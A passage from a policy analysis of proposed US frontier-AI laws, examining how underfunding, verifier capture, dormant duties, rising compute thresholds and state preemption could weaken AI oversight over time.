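| Is there a review or an expiry date? | No expiry, and a yearly review of the framework rules | No review of the law as a whole |

### A regulator without a budget

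*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates its regulator in one line of its definitions. That line provides only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. In American law, whoever appoints an official can usually also dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise, and this bill doesn't.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and set up two confidential reporting systems. But the bill's only funding is a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them, probably the cheapest part of the job. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have given the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion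 Draft*.

That money may still come through a separate Obernolte bill, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced the bill in June. However, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets. The funding would also be for CAISI, while the July FRONTIER Act gives the main duties to the Under Secretary.

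Neither version gave the head of the office much independence. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would also appoint the CAISI director. All three current proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and the Commerce Secretary would face a similar conflict when deciding whether to suspend a profitable American model.

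The July bill makes this worse by giving the Secretary alone the power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement to impose or lift an order.

### Verifiers who depend on their clients

Some scholars call the verifier system a regulatory market. The government licenses several private verifiers, which compete for work from developers, and each developer must hire one. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that supports this approach, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favours verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

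A regulatory market could resist capture partly because verifiers can pay more than a government can, which may make it easier for them to hire people who understand the models. Verifiers can also change their methods without waiting for new regulations. A company that won over one verifier would still have to worry about the official who licensed that verifier.

The weakness is that verifiers compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient one. Suppose a verifier expects to earn $50 million from a client over the next few years. If it reports a serious problem, there is a 20% chance that the client replaces it, so honesty costs it $10 million on average. If it overlooks the problem, there might be a 2% chance that something goes visibly wrong and it loses its licence. If its whole business is worth $150 million, that risk costs it only $3 million on average, so it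 can expect to make more money by being lenient.

Now suppose the regulator has a second verifier repeat one assessment in ten. A repeat would expose the omission, and the first verifier would lose its licence. This adds $15 million to the expected cost of leniency, so the first verifier is better off reporting honestly. Frequent rechecks can therefore deter leniency more than the distant threat of a disaster does. The July bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but doesn't require any, so an office with no money might never order one.

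A private verifier would have so few possible clients that losing one could ruin it. In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could assess so few labs faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The July bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one, much as offshore operators tried another district office when the first refused.

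The bill does contain several protections against capture of the verifiers:

- Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry.
- Verifiers send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't veto a report before officials saw it, as Anthropic could have done with METR's review of its risk report.
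- Developers must give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and verifiers must disclose any important limits on what they could see.
- A verifier can lose its licence if it stops being independent, if its methods become obsolete, or if the safeguards it approved turn out to be inadequate.

The last protection addresses decay quite directly, because it covers the case where a good verifier falls behind. But it works only if the Under Secretary's staff can recognise an outdated method.

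Other protections depend on later regulations. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary must write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and sources of funding, which could be strict or weak. The bill itself forbids developers from tying a yearly auditor's pay to the audit's results, but it doesn't forbid this for verifiers. The Under Secretary could add such a ban by regulation, and a successor could remove it.

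The bill's limits on lawsuits undermine Freedman's idea of accountability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is arguably justified, since a small firm could not pay for a catastrophe and might refuse to do the work without it. But the bill also protects careless verifiers, so the main penalty left for carelessness is losing the licence.

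Verifiers also apply a generous standard. They accept a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading of this standard, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits could pass even with a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $40 billion. Developers will know the most about a model's likely benefits and have a strong incentive to estimate them high.

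The bill's clearest safeguard against capture is a yearly GAO report on how independent the verifiers are and what threatens their independence. The reports would continue even if people stopped paying attention to AI. But the bill schedules no similar audit of the official who licenses the verifiers.

### Duties that could lie dormant

Several parts of the July bill take effect only if an official does something first. A regulator that had lost its resources or its willingness to act could leave them unused without breaking the law.

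The most important example is the duty of very large developers to hire a verifier, which begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on clients. The licensing rules are due within 180 days of the law passing, but there is no deadline for the first licence. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence came the same day, these developers would not need a verifier until about 18 months after the law passed. If no licence ever came, they would never need one. Something similar happened to the offshore safety case at the MMS.

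State enforcement has a similar weakness, since voters elect most state attorneys general. The attorneys general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, which would give the public a second enforcer that doesn't answer to the president, rather like the outside groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism. This provision may owe more to bargaining over state powers than to worry about decay, but it would still help.

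To bring these suits, though, state attorneys general must first opt in under the Under Secretary's regulations, and the bill allows but doesn't require the Under Secretary to write the opt-in procedures. An official who never wrote them might be able to keep the states out, or at least delay them. Once the US attorney general has sued a developer, the states can't sue over the same violations until that case ends. A lenient US attorney general might therefore sue first and settle for little.

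The bill also makes inaction hard to see. The Secretary must publish final emergency orders, notify Congress of every order and report twice a year on how the department has used the power. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision to do nothing after a verifier warns of imminent catastrophe. Similarly, the NRC was slow to explain why it had dropped its order to close Davis-Besse. States that had opted in would at least see the verifiers' reports, but they couldn't suspend a model themselves.

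The bill makes the Secretary's emergency power the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised or politically motivated restrictions, which is a reasonable aim given how the Department of War treated Anthropic. But it also means that capturing or intimidating one person could disable the power entirely.

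Employees could reveal some of what officials overlook, as they did at Boeing and the Millstone nuclear plant. The June draft included whistleblower protections, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the July bill left them out. An employee could still report an incident through a confidential channel open to the public, but the Under Secretary has to review only the reports from developers and may ignore those from the public.

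### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary must reconsider the bill's thresholds every two years and publish the reasons for keeping or changing them. This is better than leaving a number in a statute for decades, but the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds and not lower them.

That restriction addresses David Sacks's complaint that a fixed computing threshold will gradually cover small companies, but not the opposite problem, that dangerous models could come to fall below the threshold. Suppose improved training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 7.5 × 10^25 in two years, which is below the threshold of 10^26. It would be just as dangerous, but the bill's duties would no longer apply to its developer unless the company had also trained a larger model.

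The bill requires the Under Secretary to account for such efficiency gains and to cover every model that presents a catastrophic risk. These requirements conflict with the ban on lowering the threshold, and only Congress could resolve that. Anthropic's draft bill sets a lower initial threshold of 10^25 operations, which leaves more room for efficiency gains but strengthens Sacks's complaint.

The financial thresholds also leave a gap. A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so a start-up could spend $5 billion developing a powerful model, keep it for internal use, earn almost nothing, and need no framework, auditor or verifier. The June draft was weaker still. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it counted a company as even an ordinary frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, whereas laws in California and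 New York apply a revenue test only to large developers.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order told several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as covered, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Measuring what a model can do should cope better with efficiency gains than counting operations. But because the process is secret, outsiders couldn't tell if officials made the test easier to avoid.

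### When the regulator runs short

An underfunded regulator would cause different problems under each of the three current proposals.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models? | What could happen if the regulator lacks staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Models come out while officials fall behind |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with government approval before release | Releases wait, or officials approve them with little checking |
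| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Fewer or less expert evaluators at each company |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement gives developers a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. If applications pile up, companies lose sales and may ask Congress for more reviewers. This may help preserve the agency's budget, even if Schiff did not intend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless someone stops it, so a shortage of officials costs the company little or nothing.

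Pressure for faster approvals can also weaken checks. Companies could ask officials to accept verifiers' conclusions without examining them, and Congress might agree, as it did when Boeing and its trade associations sought more delegation at the FAA. Officials with a long backlog can also clear it by approving the models in it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

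The SAFE draft avoids the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. METR's team at Anthropic has some of the same access but no legal authority.

But evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see problems as its engineers do, and the company could offer them better-paid jobs. The NRC's seven-year limit on inspectors' postings would probably be too long in AI, where an evaluator might see dozens of models in that time.

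The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a model broke into someone's computer system, that person could sue even if the regulator had lost interest. Liability is therefore fairly resistant to agency decay, but it is a poor deterrent to a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability is what would attach consequences to a framework's other obligations, but notes that the principle is hard to turn into a workable legal standard.

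Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. This power would be hard to maintain under pressure, because it would burden companies immediately, while nobody could easily show which accidents it had prevented. It would need at least as much protection as a safety inspection programme, and probably more.

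### Executive orders and state laws

An executive order can start oversight quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, while most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after becoming law. But a president can cancel an order as easily as Interior secretaries split and recombined the offshore regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

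State laws are slower to change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The laws mostly require disclosure, which takes an agency less effort than inspection because anyone can notice when a company hasn't published a required document. Checking whether the document is accurate takes much more work.

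Having three state laws could also slow decay, since an election in one state doesn't change the government of another. Coffee made a similar point about the European Union, though the Commission's proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act shows that this protection is limited.

The July FRONTIER Act would have removed much of this backup by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targeted. If the federal office had then gone unfunded, the states could not have filled the gap. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. That may do more to help oversight last than anything else in them, though the debate over those laws has mainly been about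 who should regulate AI.

### An expiry date, then none

The June draft's auditing and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if Congress had a 90% chance of renewing them each time, the chance that it would renew them all ten times over 30 years would be about 35% (0.9^10).

The same draft would have frozen the broadest state powers, as developers wanted, but only until the law expired. Companies would therefore have had a reason to support renewal. That wouldn't have guaranteed it, as the lapse of the chemical security programme shows.

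The July bill dropped the expiry date, which prevents an accidental lapse but also makes the limits on state laws permanent. Congress could instead have scheduled a review of the whole law without letting it expire, as McDonnell and Taub propose for financial regulation. The bill does require yearly reviews of the rules for safety frameworks. These would help keep the rules current, but the Under Secretary would be reviewing the office's own work.

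A provisional emergency order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding of imminent risk. These time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken order, but they also mean that a restriction ends if officials lose interest or run short of staff.

### A weak law now or a durable one later

Supporters of quick legislation can reply that a bill's durability doesn't matter if the bill never passes. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff argues that Congress can't wait, and points to its failure to regulate social media. The July FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September.

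This reply can be right. Suppose a weak regulator would cut the yearly risk by a tenth for five years before decaying completely, and a durable one would cut it by the same amount for 20 years. If Congress has a 50% chance of passing the weak bill and a 10% chance of passing the durable one, the weak bill offers an expected 2.5 years of protection and the durable bill offers two. The durable bill would be better only if its chance of passing were above 12.5%. The case for the weak bill is even stronger if much of the danger comes in the next few years.

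A weak regulator can also improve. The NRC had existed for four years when Three Mile Island melted down, so it already had the staff and legal powers to regulate more strictly afterwards. An AI regulator that did little more than collect incident reports would at least give later legislators evidence that isn't available now.

But the calculation holds only if a weak law does no harm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed by then, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. A weak law may also reassure the public, as Crowe's account would predict, and make a better one harder to pass.

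It also isn't clear that making oversight durable would lose a bill many votes. Congress could set a deadline for the first verifier's licence, make the Under Secretary publish the number of qualified staff each year, and require the Secretary to tell Congress whenever the department declines to act on a verifier's warning. None of these would require more of developers. A protected budget or a fixed term would be harder to pass, because Congress would have to give up some control over spending and the president some control over appointments.
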